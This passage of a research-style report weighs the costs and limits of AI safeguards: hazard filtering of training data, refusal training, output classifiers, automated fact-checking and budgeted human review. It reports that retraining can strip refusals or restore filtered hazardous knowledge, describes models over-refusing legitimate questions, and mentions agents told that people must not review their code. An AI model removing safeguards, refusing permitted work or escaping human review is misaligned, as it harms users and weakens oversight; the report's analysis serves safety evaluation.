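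It is unclear whether larger models will be harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues' protein models all had the same amount.

Developers may be able to strengthen a filter during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text and also interrupted normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. Restoring this ability in a 1-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to the $50 run, the cost would be only about $1,000, so finding the data would remain an attacker's main difficulty.

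Filtering an open-weight model's training data protects against people who can't retrain the model to restore the missing knowledge. That protection ends once someone else does the retraining and publishes the result, because nobody then has to repeat the work.

A filter can be worth its cost even if it prevents only part of the harm. Suppose the $50 million model would cause $20 million of expected harm if released without a filter. A $415,000 filter pays for itself if it prevents just over 2% of that harm. If it also removes useful knowledge worth $1 million, it has to prevent about 7%. Estimating the expected harm is a task for threat modelling.

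### What a host can change after release

A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it and respond to misuse. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic banned accounts involved in suspicious biological research and restricted others to weaker models. A developer can't do either to someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

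| | Hazard filtering | Refusal training | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | 0.61% to 0.83% of training operations in "Deep Ignorance" | Part of post-training, with no separate figure | Building and testing, including 1,736 hours of red-teaming |
| Per-output cost | None | None | About 0.83% of serving costs, as estimated above |
| Useful knowledge lost | Some knowledge of nearby subjects, for every user | Answers to harmless questions that the model refuses | At most 0.05% of answers on average, but more in some fields |
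| Protection if hosted | Lasts as long as the model, unless users supply the missing facts | Lasts until users find a way around it | Lasts as long as the developer keeps it up to date |
| Protection if downloaded | Lasts until someone retrains the model on suitable data | A few hundred steps of retraining can remove it | Ends when a user runs the model without it |

Filtering the training data still helps with a hosted model, because a user who gets past the classifier reaches a model that wasn't trained on the removed material. But filtering can't stop the model from using dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to hazard questions, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both retraining and supplied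 information.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering training data one of the most durable defences available, but also recommends other safeguards, partly because researchers don't yet know which training texts lead to which abilities.

A developer that hosts its model can also give some users access to more knowledge than others. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a version that has the missing knowledge. The developer could make that version by training the filtered model further, which should cost much less than training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a possibly cheaper arrangement in which everyone uses the filtered model, but it can search a database of the removed material only for trusted users.

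### What developers say about their filters

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues examined public statements by several of these developers in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, how they had done it or how well it had worked.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how broad the term "safety filtering" can be. The model's developers removed duplicate text, sexually explicit material and sensitive personal information, and left filters for specific harms to future work. This filtering may protect privacy, but it is very different from removing knowledge of how to make a weapon.

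According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both models have open weights, and other researchers have already improved some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities by retraining it on viral genomes. Nobody knows how much of the filter's effect they reversed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

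## What does checking outputs against outside sources cost and catch?

The classifiers in the previous section detect dangerous subjects but don't help with ordinary false statements, because a wrong dose of a common drug looks like a right one until someone compares it with a source. Software can now make that comparison for a few cents an answer, but it still misses many errors on specialist subjects. Checking every answer as strictly as possible wastes money.

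### One answer, step by step

Suppose a patient with weak kidneys asks about Corvanil, an invented drug, and a model gives this entirely correct reply: "Corvanil lowers blood pressure. The usual starting dose is 10 mg a day, but with your kidneys you should start at 5 mg. In March the manufacturer added a warning about grapefruit juice. Most people feel fine on it." A fact-checking program typically works in five steps and can go wrong at each one.

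Checking an answer against outside sources starts with splitting it into separate claims. This can make a true statement false, for example if "you should start at 5 mg" is separated from a condition about kidneys. To test how much this matters, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, took 276 medical answers that earlier researchers had split into 5,755 minimal claims. They regrouped the claims into 2,524 passages that kept reasons and conditions together. GPT-5.4's F1 score for finding false statements rose from 0.32 to 0.43.

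The program then decides which claims need checking. A claim like "Most people feel fine on it" is too vague to check. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a method called VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and another called FaStFact reduces searching by first judging claims on a model's confidence alone. Fewer searches save money, but FaStFact's approach can miss a wrong dose if the model is confident about it.

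The program then searches for sources and might find last year's Corvanil leaflet, which lacks the grapefruit warning. Search services often supply only short extracts from each page. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that the evidence may be in a table or footnote that the extract leaves out, so the program may reject a true claim.

The program then checks whether the sources support each claim. If the leaflet gives 10 mg as the dose for adults under 65, a verifier that misses the age limit may accept a claim that 10 mg is the dose for everyone.

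Finally, the program corrects or withholds the claims that failed the check. If it wrongly rejected the 5 mg claim and deleted it, the patient would see only the 10 mg dose, and a correct answer would become dangerous.

### What a check costs

The program splits each answer into claims once but repeats most of the other work for every claim. In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which became a standard way to check long answers. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, decides whether it is relevant, writes and runs five Google searches, and gives a verdict. Each claim takes eight model calls and five searches. The four checkable claims about Corvanil would need 32 calls and 20 searches, and an answer with 60 claims would need 480 calls and 300 searches.

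Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared SAFE with the older FActScore and their own method, BAFE. Three people judged whether each of 786 claims from biographies was true, and the majority judgment counted as correct.

| Method | Sources | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
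| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | A Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page doesn't support the claim | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates or irrelevant text, which may explain why it did worse than BAFE at seven times the price.

Human checking costs far more than automated checking. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions, which took around 10 hours because the students had to read the papers. At an illustrative $30 an hour, that comes to $30 an answer if the 10 hours was their combined time, or $60 if each student spent 10 hours. The students agreed on whether a cited work supported a claim 92.5% of the time. SAFE matched their joint verdict 81.8% of the time, and a verifier that could open the full text matched it 87.9% of the time.

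Reading full texts is often the main expense. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), checking one academic citation cost 1.1 to 1.2 cents, and about 1 cent of that went to finding the relevant passage in the cited article. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) reports 1.3 cents in model fees for a claim with an image, plus 0.3 cents for an image search. At about 1 cent a claim, checking a million answers with 20 claims each would cost $200,000.

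When the developer already has the source document, as when summarising a report, a much smaller model can do most of the checking. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a large model once, to read the short answer. A model with 435 million parameters, which needs less than 1 GB of memory, then compares the answer with the document.

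Checking fewer, longer passages can also save money, depending on which model does the grouping. An automatic version of Iqbal and colleagues' method cut the number of verifier calls by 73% and their cost by 54%. But when GPT-5.4 also did the splitting and grouping, the whole process cost 19.1% more than checking minimal claims. When the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did the splitting and grouping, the process cost 34.1% less.

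Speed also matters if the user is waiting. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reduced the average time to check an answer from about 104 seconds with VeriScore to 23, mostly by extracting and judging claims faster.

### What a check catches

An F1 score of 0.43 is low. GPT-5.4 would get that score if, for example, it caught 43% of the false statements and 43% of its alarms were correct.

In that test, GPT-5.4 judged each statement from memory. Iqbal and colleagues also let it search the web and PubMed, a database of medical research, for up to five rounds. On a held-out set of answers, searching raised the score only from 0.491 to 0.497. Searching helped more when the verifier could leave doubtful statements undecided. Counting only verdicts with at least 90% confidence raised the score to 0.552 but left 39% of statements without a verdict. A developer would have to withhold those statements, release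 them unchecked or have people review them.

Longer answers are also more likely to trigger false alarms. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and the developer blocks any answer with a rejected claim. The developer would then block 11% of entirely correct answers with four claims, and 46% of those with 20. A developer with long answers is therefore better off correcting or removing individual claims than blocking whole answers, despite the danger in the Corvanil example.

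Shorter answers contain fewer errors and take less checking. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 5.5% of the claims were unsupported, compared with 9.5% at about 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography has almost nine times as many unsupported claims and takes five times as much checking.

### How often current models are wrong

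A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Measured rates depend so heavily on the questions that no single figure describes a model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and found errors in 0.8% of claims and a major error in 5.8% of answers, according to Aigazine. The same model's hallucination rate was 53.8% on Fan and colleagues' much harder questions.

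The benchmark requires citations and counts a claim, even a true one, as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For coding, the hallucination rate is the share of whole answers that use invented packages or functions. The table shows how models did when they could search the web while answering.

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
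|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search made invented references much rarer. With search, 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions had a faulty reference, but in 29.5% the cited work didn't support the claim. A program can quickly check whether a reference exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it.

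Newer models have since replaced both. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recent models on specialist questions without letting them search. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 4% and 11%.

A model with a low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily know more. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%. Its net score was 46, so it got about 22% wrong if the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. On the same assumption, that score and its hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable would be the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about half the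 benefit of a correct one.

Some errors persist even though they are easy to catch. Models still name software packages that don't exist, although a developer can look up each name in a package registry for almost nothing. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models in use that year and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist. The best model of 2024 already had a rate of 3.6%.

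### BudgetVerify's three levels of checking

*BudgetVerify*, the working paper on selective checking, uses FinQA, a set of 8,281 questions about company reports. Many of the questions require arithmetic on figures from a table. Its router chooses one of three levels of checking for each answer.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Low | Returns the answer unchecked |
| Medium | Keeps the answer unless it finds an obvious slip, such as a miscopied figure |
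| High | Solves the question again without seeing the first answer, does the arithmetic with a calculator, checks that the figures appear in the report, and compares the two answers |

To train the router, the researchers ran all three levels on 6,251 questions and recorded whether each final answer was correct and how many tokens it used. The best level for a question is the one with the highest value of

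correct − λ × cost

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and λ is the price of computation. Suppose, for illustration, that low costs 1 unit and high costs 4, and only high gets a question right. When λ is 0.1, high scores 0.6 and low scores −0.1, so the expensive check is worthwhile. When λ is 0.5, high scores −1 and low scores −0.5, so it is better to accept the wrong answer.

The researchers trained a separate router for each of 26 prices between 0 and 1. Each router's inputs are the question, some statistics about the report, and the first answer with its stated confidence. The router selects a level before any check takes place.

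The curves of accuracy against tokens had the same shape for all six models tested, three sizes of GPT-5.4 and three Qwen models. Accuracy rose quickly as the routers began to use checks, then levelled off as they moved to checks that used more tokens. The routers often matched or nearly matched the accuracy of running high checks on every answer, while using fewer tokens. As noted earlier, the strongest check may sometimes change correct answers.

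Stronger models already answered many questions correctly, so their savings came mainly from the router leaving those answers alone. Weaker models made more mistakes that a check could repair.

Every model also made errors that no level fixed. In each test the same model wrote and checked the answers, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes when checking. Before using the method, the developer needs thousands of questions with known answers and has to run every level on them. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* describes a method that avoids some of this work by learning during use, and reports higher accuracy at lower cost than any single verifier in its tests.

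### Training a model to say it doesn't know

Developers can also pay to train a model to make fewer false statements. *FactAlign* (2024) did this using a checking process similar to SAFE's. This requires checks only on the answers used in training, and the researchers saved money by searching Wikipedia instead of Google.

Another approach is to train a model to decline questions it can't answer reliably. As *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) explains, reinforcement learning often gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points and declining scores 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only when

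p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If k is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if k is 9, when it is more than 90% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for declining controls the balance between accuracy and false answers.

Simply telling a model about the penalty works less well. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, leading models typically declined to answer less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. They rarely declined even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points, which means a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

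Training can also make a model refuse too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups of attempts at the same question contain only wrong answers and refusals. The refusals score above the group's average, so the model learns to refuse before it has learned to answer.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of subjects correctly. Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. However, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all questions.

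Because of such refusals, the cost of this training grows with the number of questions. Suppose the training itself costs $200,000 and the service answers 10 million questions a year. Checking every answer at BAFE's price of 6.7 cents would cost $670,000. If the trained model declines 500,000 questions (5%) that it would have answered correctly, and each refusal costs the user 50 cents, the refusals add $250,000, for a total of $450,000. If the share of such refusals rises above 9.4%, training costs more than checking. This comparison assumes that training and checking prevent the same amount of harm, which a developer would have to measure.

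Refusals can contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist and inspected 64 responses in which the model declined to answer. Of these, 17.2% included false information about something related.

### Which claims suit which method

Training works best for stable facts that many sources repeat, such as the boiling point of water. The developer pays for that training only once. Training is a poor choice for recent events because the model would need more training after every change. A search can find today's news but costs money each time.

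Specialist claims are harder. Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, and about ones they had made up. The models more often declined to answer about the invented items and guessed about the real ones, perhaps because they had seen just enough about the real ones in training to make a guess plausible. Training a model to decline is therefore likely to be hardest for obscure real topics, where declining would help most. Checking against the full text of a good source is worth more for these topics, provided the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost.

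When sources disagree, a verdict of true or false can mislead, and a better answer would describe the disagreement. There is little evidence on how well models do this. In a small test of older models, reported in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo had trouble with conflicting evidence even when told to decline if the evidence was insufficient.

All these checks rely on their sources. If an attacker plants a false article about Corvanil and the search finds it, the verifier may approve the false claim and reject the true one. Requiring two sources helps only if they are independent, since the attacker can publish the same falsehood on several sites. A fixed database that the developer controls is harder to manipulate, but it won't cover recent events.

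Some claims have no public source. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used seven models to write 5,880 misleading articles and an AI agent with web search to check them. Some articles attributed invented claims to real institutions and government agencies, and the agent could not settle those claims without experts or unpublished data. Checking the articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing them. A developer that keeps searching for evidence on such claims can spend a lot without reaching a verdict, so it needs a spending limit for each claim and a rule for handling claims still unresolved at that limit.

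## When is human review worth paying for?

When software can't settle a claim, a developer can pay a person to judge the answer. At the illustrative $6 per review used earlier, few services can afford human review of every output, so the developer has to choose which ones to review. The right choice depends on whether the developer wants to stop errors or measure how often they occur.

### Stopping errors and measuring them

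Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers, 2% of them contain errors, and the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the errors, as in the earlier cost model. The error rate is then 12% among the risky answers and about 0.9% among the rest. The developer can pay for 1,000 reviews, and we assume for simplicity that reviewers recognise every error in the answers they check.

| Answers reviewed | Errors found | Estimated error rate for the service |
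|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the riskiest tenth | 120 | None |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 20 | 2%, give or take 0.9 points |
| 500 from the riskiest tenth and 500 from the rest | 64 | 2%, give or take 0.8 points |

Reviewing only risky answers stops six times as many errors as reviewing at random, but it gives no information about the other 90,000 answers. A developer that took the risky group's 12% error rate as its overall rate would overestimate it by a factor of six. The mixed sample can both stop errors and estimate the overall rate if the developer weights the results so that the risky group counts for 10% of the estimate and the rest for 90%. Neither use covers deliberate attacks, which call for expert testers.

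When the aim is to stop errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, a $6 review of a risky answer is worthwhile if an uncaught error would cost more than $62.50. For an answer chosen at random, the error would have to cost more than $375.

Using human review to measure the error rate can be worth paying for even when each error costs little, because the result can guide much larger spending. In the cost model, if each error costs $2, automated checks at 5 cents each are worth running on every output only if the error rate is above about 3.1%. A service with 10 million outputs a year and an error rate of 2% would lose $180,000 a year by checking them all. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 outputs costs $6,000 and would usually be enough to avoid that mistake.

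Developers can also group outputs by the confidence the model reports, even if the model is overconfident. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. GPT-5.5 got 80.54% of them right. The researchers repeatedly drew 200 of its answers and estimated its accuracy from those alone. When they sampled each confidence group in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, a little better than the 2.8 points expected from a simple random sample. When they took equal numbers from every group, the error rose to 4.56 points, because many of the checked answers came from very small groups.

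### Dividing labels between tasks

A developer usually wants to measure several error rates with one budget. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. A task should get human labels in proportion to

√(wA ÷ c)

where w is the importance of measuring the task accurately, c is the cost of one label and A is its difficulty. Difficulty is the variation in human labels that an automated verifier's grades can't explain. If the verifier is no help and a share p of answers contain the error, A is p(1 − p). With a budget of B dollars, the number of labels for each task is

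n = B × √(wA ÷ c) ÷ (the sum of √(wAc) over all tasks)

Suppose a medical service has $2,900 to measure three faults. Half of its answers are too long, 10% overlook a rare disease and 20% give a wrong dose. Only a specialist can recognise the rare disease, so labelling that fault costs $4 per answer.

| Fault | w | A | c | √(wA ÷ c) | √(wAc) | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | 1 | 0.25 | $1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | $500 |
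| Rare disease overlooked | 4 | 0.09 | $4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 300 | $1,200 |
| Wrong dose | 9 | 0.16 | $1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1,200 | $1,200 |

The values of √(wAc) add up to 2.9, and $2,900 divided by 2.9 is 1,000. Multiplying each √(wA ÷ c) by 1,000 gives the number of labels.

The square root arises because each further label on the same task helps less, so a task four times as difficult gets only twice as many labels. The weighted uncertainty about a task is wA ÷ n, so the next dollar reduces it by about wA ÷ (cn²). In the example, this marginal return is one millionth for all three tasks.

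Giving every task the same number of labels, about 483, would leave 46% more weighted uncertainty than the rule. The developer would have to spend about $4,240 to make up the difference. Dividing the money equally instead would leave only 12% more, so a developer that can't estimate difficulty could reasonably start there.

### Learning the difficulty during review

Nobody knows A until people have labelled some answers. A separate pilot study would provide an estimate, but it uses part of the budget, and a small pilot can give a wrong estimate. For example, if the first three answers reviewed for a task are all correct, the task's estimated difficulty is zero, and the rule would never assign it another label.

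Ye and colleagues avoid this by estimating difficulty as they go. They buy three labels for every task, estimate each task's difficulty and add a margin for uncertainty, which is large when a task has few labels. The next label goes to the task with the highest value of

w × (estimated difficulty + margin) ÷ (cn²)

They then update the estimates and repeat until the money runs out. A task that looked easy only by chance gets more labels later, because its margin stays large while the other tasks' values fall. A developer that reviews in daily batches can update the estimates once a day.

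In a simulation with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, this method left 3.4% more uncertainty than an allocation based on the tasks' true difficulties, while giving every task the same number of labels left 36.4% more. The method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey, in which GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's answers to 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5% of the labels. Every survey question had the same importance and cost, and difficulty varied less than in the simulation.

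At $6 a label, saving 4.5% of 2,000 labels is worth $540, which might not pay for an engineer to set up the method. Saving 22.7% is worth about $2,700. The method is therefore most useful to a developer whose tasks differ greatly in importance, cost or difficulty. When Ye and colleagues made all three vary in the survey data, the method's error was up to 40% lower than equal allocation's.

### Correcting an automated verifier with human labels

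Human labels are more useful when they correct a cheap verifier than when they replace it. Suppose a verifier flags 8% of 100,000 answers as wrong. People review a random sample of 500 and find errors in 12%, while the verifier flagged 9% of the same sample. The verifier seems to underestimate the error rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% + (12% − 9%), or 11%.

Ye and colleagues use a version that relies on the verifier only as far as its grades have been useful:

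estimate = human rate + λ × (verifier's rate on all answers − verifier's rate on the reviewed answers)

When λ is 1, the estimate is 11%, as before. When λ is 0, it is the human reviewers' 12%, and the verifier has no effect. The best λ depends on how closely the verifier's grades correlate with people's. If automated grades are plentiful, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of human labels needed by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%. The best λ was 0 for 26 of the 68 survey questions, and on most of those GPT-4.1-mini had predicted the same answer for everyone.

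Choi and colleagues study a different correction, which uses people only to measure the verifier's mistakes. Let s be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, a the share of wrong answers it accepts and q the share of all answers it accepts. The model's accuracy is then

θ = (q − a) ÷ (s − a)

If s is 95%, a is 20% and q is 80%, the accuracy is 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. The estimate is uncertain because people label only some answers and the verifier grades only some. The best ratio between the two is

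human labels ÷ automated grades = √(Um ÷ Vh)

where h is the price of a human label and m the price of an automated grade. U and V measure the two sources of uncertainty:

U = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(a(1 − a))]² ÷ (s − a)²

V = q(1 − q) ÷ (s − a)²

In the example, U is 0.115 and V is 0.284. At $6 per human label and the earlier price of 0.65 cents per GPT-4o grade, the developer should buy about 48 automated grades for each label. To estimate accuracy with a standard error of 1 percentage point, it would need about 1,210 labels and 57,800 grades, which would cost about $7,630. Direct human review would take 1,600 labels and cost $9,600.

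Even if the verifier is free, it isn't worth using when U is at least θ(1 − θ), which is 0.16 here. Suppose it accepts 40% of wrong answers instead of 20%. Its accuracy falls only from 92% to 88%, but U rises to 0.245. Correcting its mistakes would take about 2,450 human labels, so the developer should ignore it. When most answers are right, a verifier that accepts almost everything can look accurate while providing little information about which answers are wrong.

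Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers. The judging model reduced the need for human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which uses images. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that makes many mistakes, would save money whenever a human label costs more than about 9 cents. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet relying on its judgments would have required four times as many human labels as direct review.

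These results reflect a weakness in this particular correction more than in verifiers in general. The correction uses the human labels to learn about the verifier but ignores what they show directly about the model's accuracy. The formula with λ uses them for both purposes. With the same invented figures and plentiful automated grades, it would require about 700 human labels for the better verifier and about 1,020 for the worse one, both well below 1,600.

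### Discarding bad answers before experts read them

On very hard problems, a model may produce many attempts of which only a few are right, and it may take an expert to tell which. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes filtering the attempts first and having experts read only those that remain. The developer limits the share of valid solutions that the filter may reject, for example to 5%. Within that limit, the filter should reject as many invalid solutions as possible.

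If a share p of solutions are valid, and the filter rejects a share T of the invalid ones and F of the valid ones, the number of solutions that experts read for each valid one they find is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) ÷ [p(1 − F)]

The filter relies on the idea that checking one suspected error is easier than judging a long proof as a whole. A language model reads the complete solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists possible errors. It then checks each suspected error 16 times, asking whether it is real and whether it invalidates the solution. The filter rejects the solution if any single error gets enough votes. Nie and colleagues compared this with simple voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times. They used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, to simulate what happens when problems are at the edge of a model's ability.

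| Share of invalid solutions rejected | No valid solutions lost | At most 5% lost | At most 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems, voting | 0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Competition problems, new filter | 0% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| Competition problems, new filter after training | 85.8% | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| Research problems, voting | 29.5% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| Research problems, new filter | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
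| Research problems, new filter after training | 57.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% |

The new filter reduced the number of invalid solutions experts would have to read by an average of 46% across the experiments, and by 57% after the researchers trained the model that checks suspected errors.

Suppose 5% of solutions are valid and an expert takes an hour to read each one, at $120 an hour. Without a filter, finding one valid solution costs $2,400. At the 5% limit on the competition problems, voting would reduce this to about $1,600, the new filter to about $830 and the trained version to about $370, excluding computing costs.

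A developer would probably save less at first. Nie and colleagues used the same solutions to choose the number of votes needed for rejection and to report their results, and they tested only mathematics. The column for no valid solutions lost also covers only the solutions in the test, so the filter could still reject valid ones elsewhere.

In a medical service, letting a bad answer through is usually a more serious mistake than sending a good one to review. The developer could reverse the rule by limiting the share of bad answers that reach users without review, then sending reviewers as few good answers as possible within that limit.

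### What it costs to choose a reviewer

Some reviewers make answers worse. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), a working paper, tests AI models as reviewers that read a draft answer and then give their own. Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly alone. Both then reviewed another model's drafts, 786 of which were correct. Haiku-4-5 corrected 98 errors but spoiled 122 correct answers, leaving 762 correct, so paying for its reviews would have been worse than using the drafts unreviewed. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 errors and spoiled 66 correct answers, leaving 813 correct.

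A developer therefore has to test reviewers on the job they will do, which requires paying for verified answers. Bui and Mai ask how few verified answers are enough to identify the best reviewer, or one within a set margin of the best. If all the reviewers gave the same answer to a question, verifying it can't change their ranking, so the developer can skip it. The developer can stop verifying the other questions once no other reviewer could catch up with the leader, whatever the remaining answers are.

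They tested this on 700 questions. The options were the drafts and three reviewers, and the margin was seven correct answers. Verifying questions at random took 599 answers on average, and verifying only questions on which the options disagreed took 250. The paper's method, which picks the question most likely to settle the choice, took 223. At $6 per answer, the three approaches would cost about $3,590, $1,500 and $1,340. Most of the saving comes from skipping questions on which all the options agree, which needs no special method.

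On new questions, the options chosen this way were right 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% when the researchers chose reviewers by their solo scores. On a second set of tasks, which involved calculating forecast errors, the two methods did equally well.

If reviews cost money, the order in which a developer buys reviews and verified answers affects the total cost. Suppose a review costs $1, a verified answer costs $4 and the reviewer agrees with the draft three times out of four. For a single question, buying the review first costs $2 on average, because the developer needs the verified answer only if the reviewer disagrees with the draft. Buying the verified answer first always costs $4. But a developer may have to buy much more evidence than the choice requires. Bui and Mai construct cases in which one purchase would settle the choice, but finding it takes about 50 purchases on average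 when 100 questions are unresolved.

Knowing which option is better doesn't show that it is good enough. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods gave different figures in only five reports, and both were wrong in all five, which proved that the methods were equally accurate. When the researchers recalculated all 48, they found that each method was right in only eight. A developer that wants to know whether to release the reports has to check some of the ones where the methods agree.

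### Growing queues and hasty reviews

Human reviewers are also less consistent than these calculations assume, especially when AI gives them more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. The company nearly reached the goal ten months later, when about 90% of the changes were labeled as written by AI.

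Each reviewer was then handling about twice as many changes. Automated review covered more of the changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed or repaired still stayed about the same. This could mean automated review replaced the lost human attention, the earlier human reviews had caught few serious faults, or some faults hadn't appeared yet. Because there were twice as many changes, the same share also means about twice as many faulty ones.

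He and colleagues studied one company, where developers chose when to start using AI, so other firms may see different effects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure more widely and warns that the extra work can tire reviewers, leading them to skim or skip reviews. Some companies have given up human review altogether. The software firm StrongDM, for example, tells its AI agents that people must not review the code.

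Overreliance, or accepting AI answers too readily, makes the problem worse. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder and less predictable, even where the AI was less accurate. It also cites work that found people check less well under time pressure and mental load. Reviewing the riskiest outputs gives people this kind of work. If they then catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, an error in a risky answer must cause a loss of $125, rather than $62.50, for a $6 review to pay for itself.

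Huang and colleagues argue that people may check too little even if they are perfectly rational. In their model, a worker can do a task personally, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. Checking is worthwhile for the worker only if

chance that the AI is wrong × chance of catching the error × worker's gain from correcting it > effort of checking

The employer usually loses more from a mistake than the worker does, and bears less of the effort. In the paper's example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A full check takes the worker 1 unit of effort, and the employer bears 30% of any effort. The table adds two invented figures: doing the task takes the worker 2.5 units of effort, and a full check catches 20% of the AI's errors.

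| | Net value to the worker | Net value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does the task | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| AI does it, and nobody checks | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI does it, and the worker checks fully | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The worker does best by handing the task over without checking, which is the worst result for the employer. With these figures, the worker switches suddenly, doing every task personally until the AI's success rate reaches about 57% and then handing over all of them unchecked. The employer's value falls from 6.8 to about 2.9 and doesn't recover until the AI succeeds about 72% of the time, so a moderately better AI system can leave the employer worse off. The size of the effect depends on invented values, but Huang and colleagues show that such sudden changes also occur under much more general assumptions.

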